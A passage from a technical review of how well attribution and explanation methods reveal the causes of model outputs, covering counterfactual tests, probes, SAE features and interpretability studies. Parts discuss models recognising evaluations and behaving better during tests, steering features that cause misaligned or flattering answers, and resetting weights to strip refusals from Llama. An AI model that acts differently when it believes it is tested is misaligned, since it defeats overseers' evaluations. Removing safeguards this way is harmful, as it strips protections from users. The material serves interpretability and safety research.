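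A method can consistently beat random selection on such a task and still have a low total. Basu and Chakraborty found that the top fifth of words by attention beat random words 95% of the time on film reviews with a Qwen model, but this win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference. If a writer's hostility comes through in every sentence of a long message, even the best choice of words may win nearly every comparison while barely changing the output.

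## Tests that change the latent property itself

A deletion test removes parts of a message and runs the model on the rest. An analyst who wants to know whether the sender's intent mattered needs to compare the original with the message that the same person would have sent with another aim. A help-desk employee who needs someone to log in again will phrase the request differently from a thief, link to a different page and perhaps leave out the deadline. In the notation used earlier, a sender with aim $z$ and circumstances $u$ writes $x = g(z, u)$. The comparison requires changing $z$, keeping $u$ fixed and generating a new $x$, whereas deletion changes $x$ directly.

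Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the average result of such a change. A concept is a property of the input that people can name, such as intent or gender. For a concept with two values, its causal concept effect on the output is

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(z = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(z = 0)\big]$$

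where $do$ again means setting a value from outside, while the rest of the writing process runs as usual. The individual version applies to one message:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}(x, z \to z') = f\big(g(z', u)\big) - f\big(g(z, u)\big)$$

Changing senders' aims gives a different answer from comparing thieves with honest senders. In the company's 1,000 messages, the filter that added one point for the "external sender" banner and one for "password" gave thieves' mail an average score of 1.91 and honest mail 0.55, a gap of 1.36. But 0.46 of the gap comes from the banner, which would not change if the same senders had different aims. Assuming that one in ten honest versions of the thieves' messages would still mention a password, the causal concept effect is 0.90.

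### Separating a word from an intent

Suppose a developer suspects that a chatbot's safety filter follows a proxy, the word "kill", and hardly responds to what the user wants. The developer writes many sets of four questions, in which the word is present or absent and the intent is harmful or benign. In this invented example, the filter flags the following shares of each kind:

| | Harmful intent | Benign intent |
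|---|---|---|
| "kill" present | 0.90 ("How do I kill my brother?") | 0.85 ("How do I kill a Python process?") |
| "kill" absent | 0.15 ("How do I make sure my brother never wakes up?") | 0.10 ("How do I stop a Python process?") |

The word raises the flag rate by 0.75 whether or not the intent is harmful, while harmful intent raises it by 0.05 with or without the word, so the developer was right that the model uses the word as a proxy for harmful intent.

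A faithful heatmap of the question about the brother should therefore give "kill" nearly all the credit and "my brother" very little. The heatmap of the first Python question should give "kill" almost as high a score, even though the question is harmless.

The first heatmap alone doesn't show the problem. Deleting "kill" from the question about the brother also removes the harmful intent, so the flag rate falls from 0.90 in the top left cell to 0.10 in the bottom right. A second filter with the 0.85 and the 0.15 swapped would depend mostly on intent, which would have an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.05 for the word. Its flag rate would fall by the same amount, so occlusion would give "kill" a score of 0.80 for both filters. The two filters differ on the Python question, where replacing "kill" with "stop" lowers the first filter's rate by 0.75 and the second's by only 0.05.

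Small effects take many questions to measure. With 30 questions in each cell, the estimate of the intent's effect would have a standard error of about 0.06, larger than the effect. The developer would need about 175 questions per cell for the effect to be twice its standard error.

The questions should also differ as little as possible apart from the word and the intent. If one question mentions a brother and the other a Python process, a filter that reacts to any mention of a person would appear to respond to intent. "How do I kill the rats in my cellar?" and "How do I kill my sister's pet rats?" make a better pair.

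### Texts written from a causal graph

Whoever writes such questions by hand has to guess what else would change along with the intent. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replace the guess with an explicit causal model that generates the texts. They built three datasets, each with its own graph of at least eight variables:

- *Workplace violence.* A model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether the nurse has experienced violence at work. Age, gender and race influence the nurse's tenure, licence, department and seniority, and all seven influence the risk.
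- *Disease detection.* A model reads a post on a medical forum and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The disease causes the symptoms, and some symptoms contribute to others.
- *CV screening.* A model rates an applicant's personal statement. Gender, race and age influence education, which affects work experience, certificates and volunteering.

An equation sets the value of each variable. The severity of a headache, for example, is

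$$H = \mathrm{round}\big(0.7\,[\text{migraine}] + 0.4\,[\text{sinusitis}] + 0.3L + 0.3N + \varepsilon\big)$$

limited to 0 (absent), 1 (mild) or 2 (strong). $L$ and $N$ are the severity of light sensitivity and nasal congestion on the same scale, each bracket is 1 if the patient has that disease, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A migraine patient with strong light sensitivity, no congestion and $\varepsilon = -0.3$ gets $0.7 + 0.6 - 0.3 = 1.0$, a mild headache.

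To find out how the post would have read without the light sensitivity, the program keeps the patient's disease and noise the same, sets $L$ to 0 and recomputes everything downstream. The headache equation now gives 0.4, which rounds to 0, so the new post mentions neither symptom. The new post is a *structural counterfactual* because the program computed the effects of the change with the same equations that produced the original.

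GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, turns the values into text. It also receives a persona and a template, which are the same for both versions of a text. Toker and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero to make its output deterministic, because random word choices could make the two versions differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. The personas and templates, many of them abstracted from real posts and personal statements, keep the deterministic texts from all telling the same story.

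This gave them 3,247 pairs of texts, with average lengths of 311 to 351 words across the three datasets. They ran five models on each pair to measure the individual effects: DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, all fine-tuned on texts from the same process, and Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

### Which explanations predicted the effects

An explanation method has to estimate a concept's effect without access to the structural counterfactual. Toker and colleagues compared eight methods in four families. Matching methods look for otherwise similar texts that have the new value of the concept, and compare the model's outputs. Counterfactual generation uses another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the text. LEACE erases a concept from the model's activations. ConceptSHAP assigns Shapley values to directions in the activations that represent concepts.

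The *error distance* measures how far the estimates are from the true effects. *Order-faithfulness* is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly says which of two concept changes moves the probability of a class further upward:

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{ICaCE}_1 - \mathrm{ICaCE}_2\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(M_1 - M_2\big)$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the method's estimates. Random estimates would be right about half the time if there were no ties.

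| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness | Order-faithfulness, DeBERTa | Order-faithfulness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned DeBERTa embeddings | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Matching, general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
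| Matching, DeBERTa embeddings without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | – |

The best method has an unusual advantage when it explains DeBERTa, because its similarity measure comes from another DeBERTa trained for the same task. On GPT-4o, its lead in order-faithfulness almost disappears. An analyst can't count on a score of 0.88 for a model whose training they can't imitate.

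Editing with a language model had been the best method on CEBaB, an earlier dataset of restaurant reviews with counterfactuals written by people. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both make the smallest edit that changes the concept, whereas a real change would also affect other parts of the text. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote both the reference counterfactuals and the matched texts, while Gemini wrote the edits. Their choice of prompt may also have hurt Gemini slightly. They call it the best of four, but in their comparison it had an order-faithfulness of 0.54, and another prompt had 0.58.

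ConceptSHAP was tested only on how it ranked concepts over a whole dataset. On average, it put 33% to 45% of concept pairs in the right order, compared with 78% to 88% for matching with fine-tuned embeddings.

Toker and colleagues also conclude that large language models react less to race, gender and age, probably because of their later training. Their results only partly support this. On the nurse interviews, Llama's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for every concept, including the department, so it was about as sensitive to demographics as to the other concepts. GPT-4o reacted more to race than any of the fine-tuned models did. Neither model had trained on these texts, so there was little reason to expect them to reproduce the effects that the researchers had written into the equations.

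Most of the concepts in LIBERTy are also less latent than intent, because the instructions to GPT-4o required their values to appear in the text. The disease is the closest equivalent to a thief's aim, since it is a hidden cause that the reader infers from symptoms. But the tests change one symptom at a time and keep the disease fixed. The same equations could produce the post that a migraine patient would have written if they had had influenza instead, which would be a much closer model of changing a sender's intent.

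### Comparing word scores with a concept's effect

LIBERTy didn't test scores for words, but completeness offers a way to test them. If the counterfactual message $\tilde{x} = g(z', u)$ is the baseline, the scores of a complete method add up to the individual concept effect with its sign reversed. For example, the three-word filter gave the thief's message a score of 5. Suppose the same sender, with an honest aim, would have written "password" once instead of twice and changed nothing else. The honest message scores 3, so the thief's aim added 2. With the honest message as the baseline, "password" gets 2 and the other words get 0. With an empty message as the baseline, "password" gets 4, which overstates the effect of the aim because the honest sender would also have used the word once.

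When a complete method uses $\tilde{x}$ as its baseline, the sum of its scores is correct by construction, so checking that sum does not test the method. A real test would run the method with its ordinary baseline, add up the scores of the words that differ between the two versions, and check whether these sums rank several concepts in the same order as their measured effects.

Adding up the scores discards how the credit divides among the words, which is what a heatmap is supposed to show. Two versions of an email also rarely correspond word for word, and a greeting that the thief left out can't receive a score. When changing the aim changes the whole message, the sum covers every word and no longer tests whether the method found the right ones.

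An analyst who already has both versions of the text can measure the concept's effect by running the model on each. Attribution is worth adding only if it reliably divides that effect among the words, and measuring the effect can't establish whether it does.

### Editing prompts that people really sent

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, Anthropic Fellows Program, August 2026) starts with odd behaviour in real conversations and looks for its causes. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An investigator, also a language model, then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In each experiment it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

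In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma usually described the output as lying between min and max, which is wrong, because the function adds min to a random number below max. The investigator renamed the parameters, and the error rates form a real two-by-two table:

| | Second parameter is "min" | Second parameter has a neutral name |
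|---|---|---|
| First parameter is "max" | 87% | 7% |
| First parameter has a neutral name | 17% | 3% |

The neutral names were not the same in every cell. Neither name alone raises the error rate much. The interaction is $87 - 7 - 17 + 3 = 66$ percentage points, so the rule is close to a logical AND. When the parameters were called "upper" and "lower", the error rate was still 57%. Gemma apparently responded to the suggestion of a range, a latent property of the two names together. A heatmap could correctly highlight "max" and "min" without showing that "upper" and "lower" would also mislead the model.

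### Explanations as predictions

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the effects of further edits. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these two thresholds is sensible because the difference between two batches of 30 responses can have a standard error of up to 13 points.

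A predictor is another language model that reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The three tools are an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations; a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in words; and a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into a few labelled directions. For claims about Gemma, the table gives the AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one.

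| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools did better than reading the conversation. The result was the same with a second target model, with more tool calls, and after an automated overnight search for better ways to use the tools.

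The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. A judge found an explicit causal statement in the natural-language autoencoder's output for 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma was asked to write an introduction for the tabloid headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" and invented a story about secret charity. When "Crew" was replaced with "Fans", the story no longer included charity. At the word "Crew", the autoencoder's output described only a 1960s television show, and the predictor wrongly predicted that the edit would make no difference.

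None of the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested scores the words of a prompt, so their results are not evidence that gradient-based or perturbation-based input attribution fails. The test's rules would also exclude occlusion, LIME and SHAP, because these methods run the model on edited prompts, which predictors may not do. A plain gradient might qualify, since it needs only the original prompt. It would be worth trying because attribution is meant to link parts of the input to the output.

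Such a trial would need the same comparison with a predictor that reads only the conversation, because even a faithful heatmap adds nothing if it highlights the words a careful reader would already have suspected. Confident explanations can also do harm. When the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors, but they were specific and often wrong, so they misled strong ones.

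### When an edit changes too much

The most serious objection to all these tests is that an edit meant to change one property may change others. In LIBERTy, one applicant's statement says she comes from a low socioeconomic background. The version with a medium background adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement. If a model rates the second version more highly, it may be responding to these achievements, although the causal graph does not connect them to her background.

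Toker and colleagues had 13 people check the texts. The annotators could find or infer 94% of the intended values, though only 85% in the applicants' statements, and rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility. They judged plausibility by whether the same person could have written the text if the concept had been different. They weren't asked whether anything else had changed, so a high rating doesn't rule out extra achievements.

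Some tests deliberately change other properties along with the latent one. In one interview, changing a nurse from male to female also moves her from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender influences department in the causal graph. The test then measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through department. An auditor who wants to know whether the model reacts to gender itself has to hold the department fixed.

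CHIVE has stricter checks for accidental changes. A language model that doesn't know the result describes what each edit changed and flags edits that changed several things. Another agent then redoes the edit from a description of its purpose, and the claim is kept only if the result is similar. Each check keeps about 90% of the claims. A third filter discards many more for having vague explanations, but the tools gave no advantage even without any of the filters.

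Another objection is that a measured effect may come from the habits of the model that writes the texts. GPT-4o might describe every disadvantaged applicant as having "persevered", and a classifier could learn to react to that word. Repeating the test with a second generator would show whether the effect depends on the first one's style. Another control is to rewrite messages without changing their intent. Suppose that harmless rewrites of harmful messages lower a filter's flag rate by 0.30, but rewrites that keep the harmful intent lower it by 0.20. Then only about 0.10 of the drop is due to intent, assuming the effects of intent and rewording are additive. This control is particularly important for LIBERTy's sensitivity scores, which sum absolute changes, so random changes in wording raise the scores instead of cancelling out.

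For some properties, nobody knows how to write a clean edit. In a comment on the forum version of the CHIVE paper, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one author gives the example of a model that refrains from seriously harming someone because it has recognised a test. The obvious experiment is to make the scenario more realistic, but it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person. The author thinks tools for reading activations are most likely to be useful in such cases. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, because the tools gave no advantage where the researchers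 could check the answers.

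## Attribution through the model's internal representation of the property

Activation-reading tools gave predictors no advantage in the CHIVE experiments, but researchers can also apply attribution to a model's activations. Attribution formulas work for any number inside a network, so an analyst can ask which features raised a filter's internal estimate of theft and, separately, how much the output depended on that estimate.

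### Two steps and the chain rule

As before, the output is $f(x) = r(h(x), x)$, where $h(x)$ is the internal estimate. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}$$

The product is the part of feature $i$'s effect that passes through the estimate. The last term is its effect by every other route.

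Suppose a filter computes

$$h = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad f = \tfrac{1}{2}h + 3x_3$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ indicate a demand for a password, a counterfeit link and the "external sender" banner. A message with all three has $h = 3$ and $f = 4.5$. Compared with an empty message, the contributions are:

| Feature | To the estimate | To the output, through the estimate | To the output, by other routes |
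|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfeit link | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banner | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two thirds of the filter's output comes from the banner. A heatmap of the estimate instead highlights the demand and the link, which are real cues to theft, so an analyst might conclude that the filter flags messages for good reasons. Setting the estimate $h$ to 0 without changing the message would reveal the banner's contribution, because the output would fall only from 4.5 to 3.

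Attributing the estimate can identify redundant cues that attributing the output misses. Suppose a model's estimate $h$ is the number of demands a thief makes, and its output is $\min(h, 1)$. If there are two demands, deleting either one lowers the estimate from 2 to 1 but leaves the output at 1. Occlusion therefore gives each demand a score of 1 for the estimate and 0 for the output. However, the scores for the estimate would be the same even if the output did not depend on the estimate.

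Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, combine the two steps in one score. They use it for connections between neurons, but it works equally well for a feature and an estimate:

$$\text{flow}_{i \to h} = \frac{A_{i \to h}}{h}\, A_h$$

Here $A_{i \to h}$ is the feature's contribution to the estimate, and $A_h$ is the estimate's contribution to the output. With integrated gradients and a zero baseline, each of the two demands contributes half of the estimate. The estimate contributes the whole output of 1, so each demand gets ½.

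### Attributing a probe's score

In a real model nobody knows where $h$ is, so researchers usually train a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{h}(x) = w^\top a(x) + c$$

where $a(x)$ is the vector of activations at some layer. The slopes of the probe's score and of the final output are then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{h}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k w_k \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i}$$

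if $a(x)$ includes every position in the text. The two heatmaps are certain to match, up to a common factor, only if the output's gradient $\partial f / \partial a$ points along $w$. Nothing in the probe's training makes this happen, because the training fits $w$ to labels and ignores the model's output. Many probes also read only the last token, while information at other positions can still reach the output.

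### A readable property may not be used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes probe results as correlational. High accuracy indicates that the activations contain information about the property, but it can mislead because a probe may memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two safeguards from earlier research. The first is a control task that gives words random labels. A probe that learns those labels just as well deserves little trust. The second, used by Elazar and colleagues, is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much the model's performance changes.

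Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied the removal test to small networks that predict closing brackets. Probes could decode the depth (the number of open brackets), but removing the depth direction had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on pairs at least ten positions apart, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

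The string "[([]" has a depth of 2, and each of its four brackets raises or lowers the depth by 1, so a heatmap for an accurate depth probe would colour all four. The heatmap for the network's prediction of the next bracket, ")", would differ, because that prediction depends only on the "(" once the network has located it.

The networks may still use depth, since other interventions suggested that attention draws on depth and distance to find the partner. The networks had only two layers, and the task depends on a single matching symbol. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the separation could be weaker where a model must combine several variables, as in judging intent. In larger networks, a removal can also have little effect because of self-repair.

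*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count well, but the activations at the objects' positions no longer affected the answer. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) reports a similar gap for harmful intent, which can be readable in a language model's middle layers while later layers still determine whether the model refuses.

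Sparse autoencoders allow a finer comparison by approximating an activation as

$$a \approx \sum_j s_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of SAE feature $j$ and $s_j$ its strength. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, to give wrong answers about whether statements were true. They ranked SAE features by $|w^\top d_j|$, which measures how strongly a truth probe responds to them, and by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 of the two rankings had only 12 SAE features in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

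Removing 16 SAE features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Repeating the test on five resamples of the data gave a smaller gap, 10.5% against 5.9%.

Part of the gap arises because the ranking uses $|w^\top d_j|$, a slope that ignores whether an SAE feature is active, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, removing the 16 SAE features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6% of the answers, more than removing the 16 from both lists. The probe had therefore picked up information that the model used, but the slopes alone were poor at identifying which SAE features carried it.

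### SHAP on SAE features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked attribution scores for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features against direct interventions. They used GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7. They trained two probes on the SAE features at a sentence's last token to predict whether a film review was positive. The linear probe was 76% accurate, and the small neural network was 74% accurate. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, with average activations as the baseline, to score each SAE feature's contribution to the probe's output.

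For the causal check, they set an SAE feature to zero (ablation) or increased it (steering) and measured the change in

$$\ell(\text{wonderful}) - \ell(\text{awful})$$

where $\ell$ is the score GPT-2 gives a word as the next one in the text.

On the neural network, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the effects of steering 116 SAE features were much lower:

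| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the correlations above 0.25 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that the methods are faithful.

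That conclusion is right, but the table is a poor test of direction because it uses scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, all three methods give SAE feature $j$ a score of $w_j(s_j - \bar{s}_j)$, where $\bar{s}_j$ is the feature's average over 100 background sentences. The test and background sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the average of $s_j - \bar{s}_j$ is close to zero, and its sign depends largely on which sentences were in the background. An average score can therefore have the wrong sign even if every individual score is correct. These chance differences are the same for all three methods, which may also explain some of their agreement.

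Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem but still did badly. Over 100 sentences, the correlation between SHAP's scores for the active SAE features and the effects of ablation averaged 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction on the linear probe, and 0.08 and 0.09 on the neural network.

The two-step decomposition suggests that this result arose because SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions tested GPT-2's choice of next word. SHAP's scores for the linear probe are exact, but they don't show whether GPT-2 relies on what the probe reads. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the interventions because they wanted to test explanations against the language model itself. The result is good evidence against presenting a probe's attribution scores as an explanation of the model's answer, but weaker evidence against SHAP.

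They also built 100 minimal pairs with known changes, either deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence or adding a clause of the form "it was wonderful." GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. They then tested whether attribution methods ranked the SAE features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones. SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance.

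Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many SAE features. The design may also have favoured insertions, because the added clause always came at the end, next to the token that the scores describe, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. After a deletion, the SAE features that represented the word may no longer be active, which would make them as hard to credit as the missing greeting in the payroll message.

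Even the success with insertions is only weak evidence that the method can explain individual sentences. SHAP scores averaged over the whole dataset, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792. Since every added clause had the same form, a fixed list of SAE features could do well.

The study covers one small model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder. Film reviewers also usually state their opinions openly, whereas thieves usually hide their intentions. Xie and Al-Moubayed argue that the task takes more than spotting words, because a classifier based on a list of sentiment words was right only 63% of the time, but a classifier that could use every word would be a stricter comparison. The scores also describe only the last token. Steering at that token alone, as in the table, instead of at every token raised SHAP's correlation with effect size from 0.21 to 0.28 on the neural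 network, so the mismatch between scoring one token and steering all of them explains only a little of the shortfall.

### Using attribution to choose what to test

Attribution can be useful even if it is only roughly right, provided that someone checks the results. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used it at OpenAI to find SAE features that cause a model to misbehave. Their sparse autoencoders typically have two million SAE features, too many to test one at a time. For each one, they estimated how much less likely a response would become if the activation returned to its average along that direction:

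$$\delta_{j,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_j)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_j\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. The loss is higher when the response is less likely. If the slope along $d_j$ is −0.2 and the activation is 3 above average in that direction, moving it back to the average should raise the loss by 0.6. The formula is gradient × input with an average baseline, applied inside the network. The method averages the score over the prompt's tokens and subtracts the score for an acceptable response to the same prompt, which reduces the influence of whatever the two responses share.

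They then steered models with each of the 100 highest-scoring SAE features, sampled new responses and had GPT-5 grade them. They tested one model that gave misaligned answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and another that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, this set contained more features that could change the behaviour than the set of 100 whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one, and its average effect was larger.

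The same SAE feature ranked first in both cases. Amplifying it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other SAE feature on either list. Amplifying it also made the model write aggressive, inflammatory text, and the words most closely related to it include "outrage" and "screaming", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". Few people would have thought to train a probe for provocative language to explain why a model flatters its users.

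Steering is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it changes what the model does. Suppressing an SAE feature in the misbehaving model comes closer to showing that it caused the behaviour than amplifying it does, since amplification shows only what the feature can cause. The study doesn't show how many effective SAE features the attribution scores missed, since nobody tested the remaining two million. It also covers only the step from internal representation to output. Finding which words of the prompt activated the "provocative" SAE feature would also require attributing its activation to the input.

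### Integrated gradients inside the network

Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that saturation makes their estimate poor, and suggest integrated gradients or LRP for such cases. Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with RelP, a method related to LRP that treats nonlinear steps such as attention weights as fixed multipliers. They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" after "The parents". They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average values.

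RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing those neurons with averages removed nearly all of it.

They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The state is a simple latent property, because the question never mentions Texas. Attribution identified 257 neurons, from which the researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and grouped them. When they suppressed the two neurons in the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. A heatmap over the question could highlight "Dallas" but could not show the intermediate step of identifying Texas. But high attribution didn't guarantee an effect. Steering a group of neurons for the general idea of a state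 left the model's top answer unchanged.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains scores for components, such as neurons or attention heads, instead of computing them with a formula. A mask between 0 and 1 mixes each component's value on the original input with its value on an altered one. Each training step draws a random budget $k$, sets the masks so that they add up to $k$, and adjusts the scores to help the network keep its original answer. Components with higher scores get masks closer to 1. This produces a ranking, so the best ten components are always among the best hundred.

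Integrated gradients corresponds to the first step of this procedure. All scores start equal, so each of the $n$ components has a mask of $k/n$, and varying $k$ moves the network along a path from the altered input to the original. The paper proves that one step of ordinary gradient descent gives, on average, the scores of integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift and a different weighting of the path. Further training lets the masks differ and can correct scores that were wrong because all the components changed together.

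On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the next-best entry scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of the model's preference for an answer survives when only the highest-ranked components keep their values, averaged over different numbers of components. Exact agreement with the full model would score about 1. At 5.6, the partial networks preferred the answer much more strongly than the full model did, which isn't faithfulness in the usual sense. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and add a measure that rewards small sets of components for preserving the answer. On that measure, Matryoshka attribution beat integrated gradients for some types of component and came close behind for others.

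Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against integrated gradients. They used attribution to find the weights responsible for refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, then reset the top 1% to their values from before the model was trained as an assistant. This largely removed the refusals with both Matryoshka attribution and expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. But the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 75% to 48% with expected gradients, and only to 72% with Matryoshka attribution. Expected gradients had found weights that mattered for refusal without separating them from weights the model needed for other tasks.

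Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, which is neither complete nor linear. The method also optimises directly for the analyst's question, as they recommended. Being exempt from the theorem doesn't guarantee correct answers, however. The method identifies which components preserve an answer across a whole dataset, so its ranking can't be used to explain why a filter flagged one particular message. Applying the benchmark version to intent would also require pairs of messages that differ only in what the sender wants.

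## What attributions have shown about harmful intent and evaluation awareness

Developers of language models often need to know whether a user wants to cause harm, or whether a model can tell that a prompt is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than with real users. Several groups have applied attribution to these two properties, using open-weight models with up to about 14 billion parameters.

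### Is this prompt a test?

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, two small Microsoft models from 2024. They had another language model write 300 prompts that present the same tasks both as tests and as requests from real users. One test prompt is a multiple-choice question with four answers about the probability of drawing a heart from a deck of cards. In the matching user request, a developer wants to check the same exercise before adding it to a tutoring app.

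Singh and Chaudhary had each Phi-3 model answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They attributed the difference between the model's scores for those two words using integrated gradients, with zero embeddings as the baseline and 50 steps. They kept only the attributions for the prompt itself, excluding those for their own instructions. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal, mostly on multiple-choice markers and impersonal phrasing. In Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% carried about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches patterns, while the larger one takes in the meaning of the whole prompt.

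That conclusion doesn't follow, because how widely the evidence is spread is a poor guide to what kind of evidence it is. A model could understand that a prompt is a test from one phrase, such as "this is part of your safety evaluation", while a model that only matches patterns could respond to dozens of formatting marks.

Redundant cues are a plausible rival explanation. The card question contains "Task:", "Which of the following", four bracketed letters and "Answer:". If the smaller model reacts only to the brackets and the larger one reacts to all of these cues, integrated gradients will spread the larger model's credit across more tokens, even though both models are matching patterns.

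The baseline could also be responsible, since the two models may react differently to a string of zero vectors. Scores can be spread out even when a model relies on a single token, as they were for the trigger word that Lee and colleagues planted.

Noise could explain the gap between the models, but not all of the larger model's result. If the top 5% of tokens carry 70% of the signal, and every token then gets the same small extra score, the share of the top 5% falls to 45% when the extra scores add up to 62.5% of the original total. Random scores from a normal distribution would give the top 5%, ranked by magnitude, a share of only about 15%.

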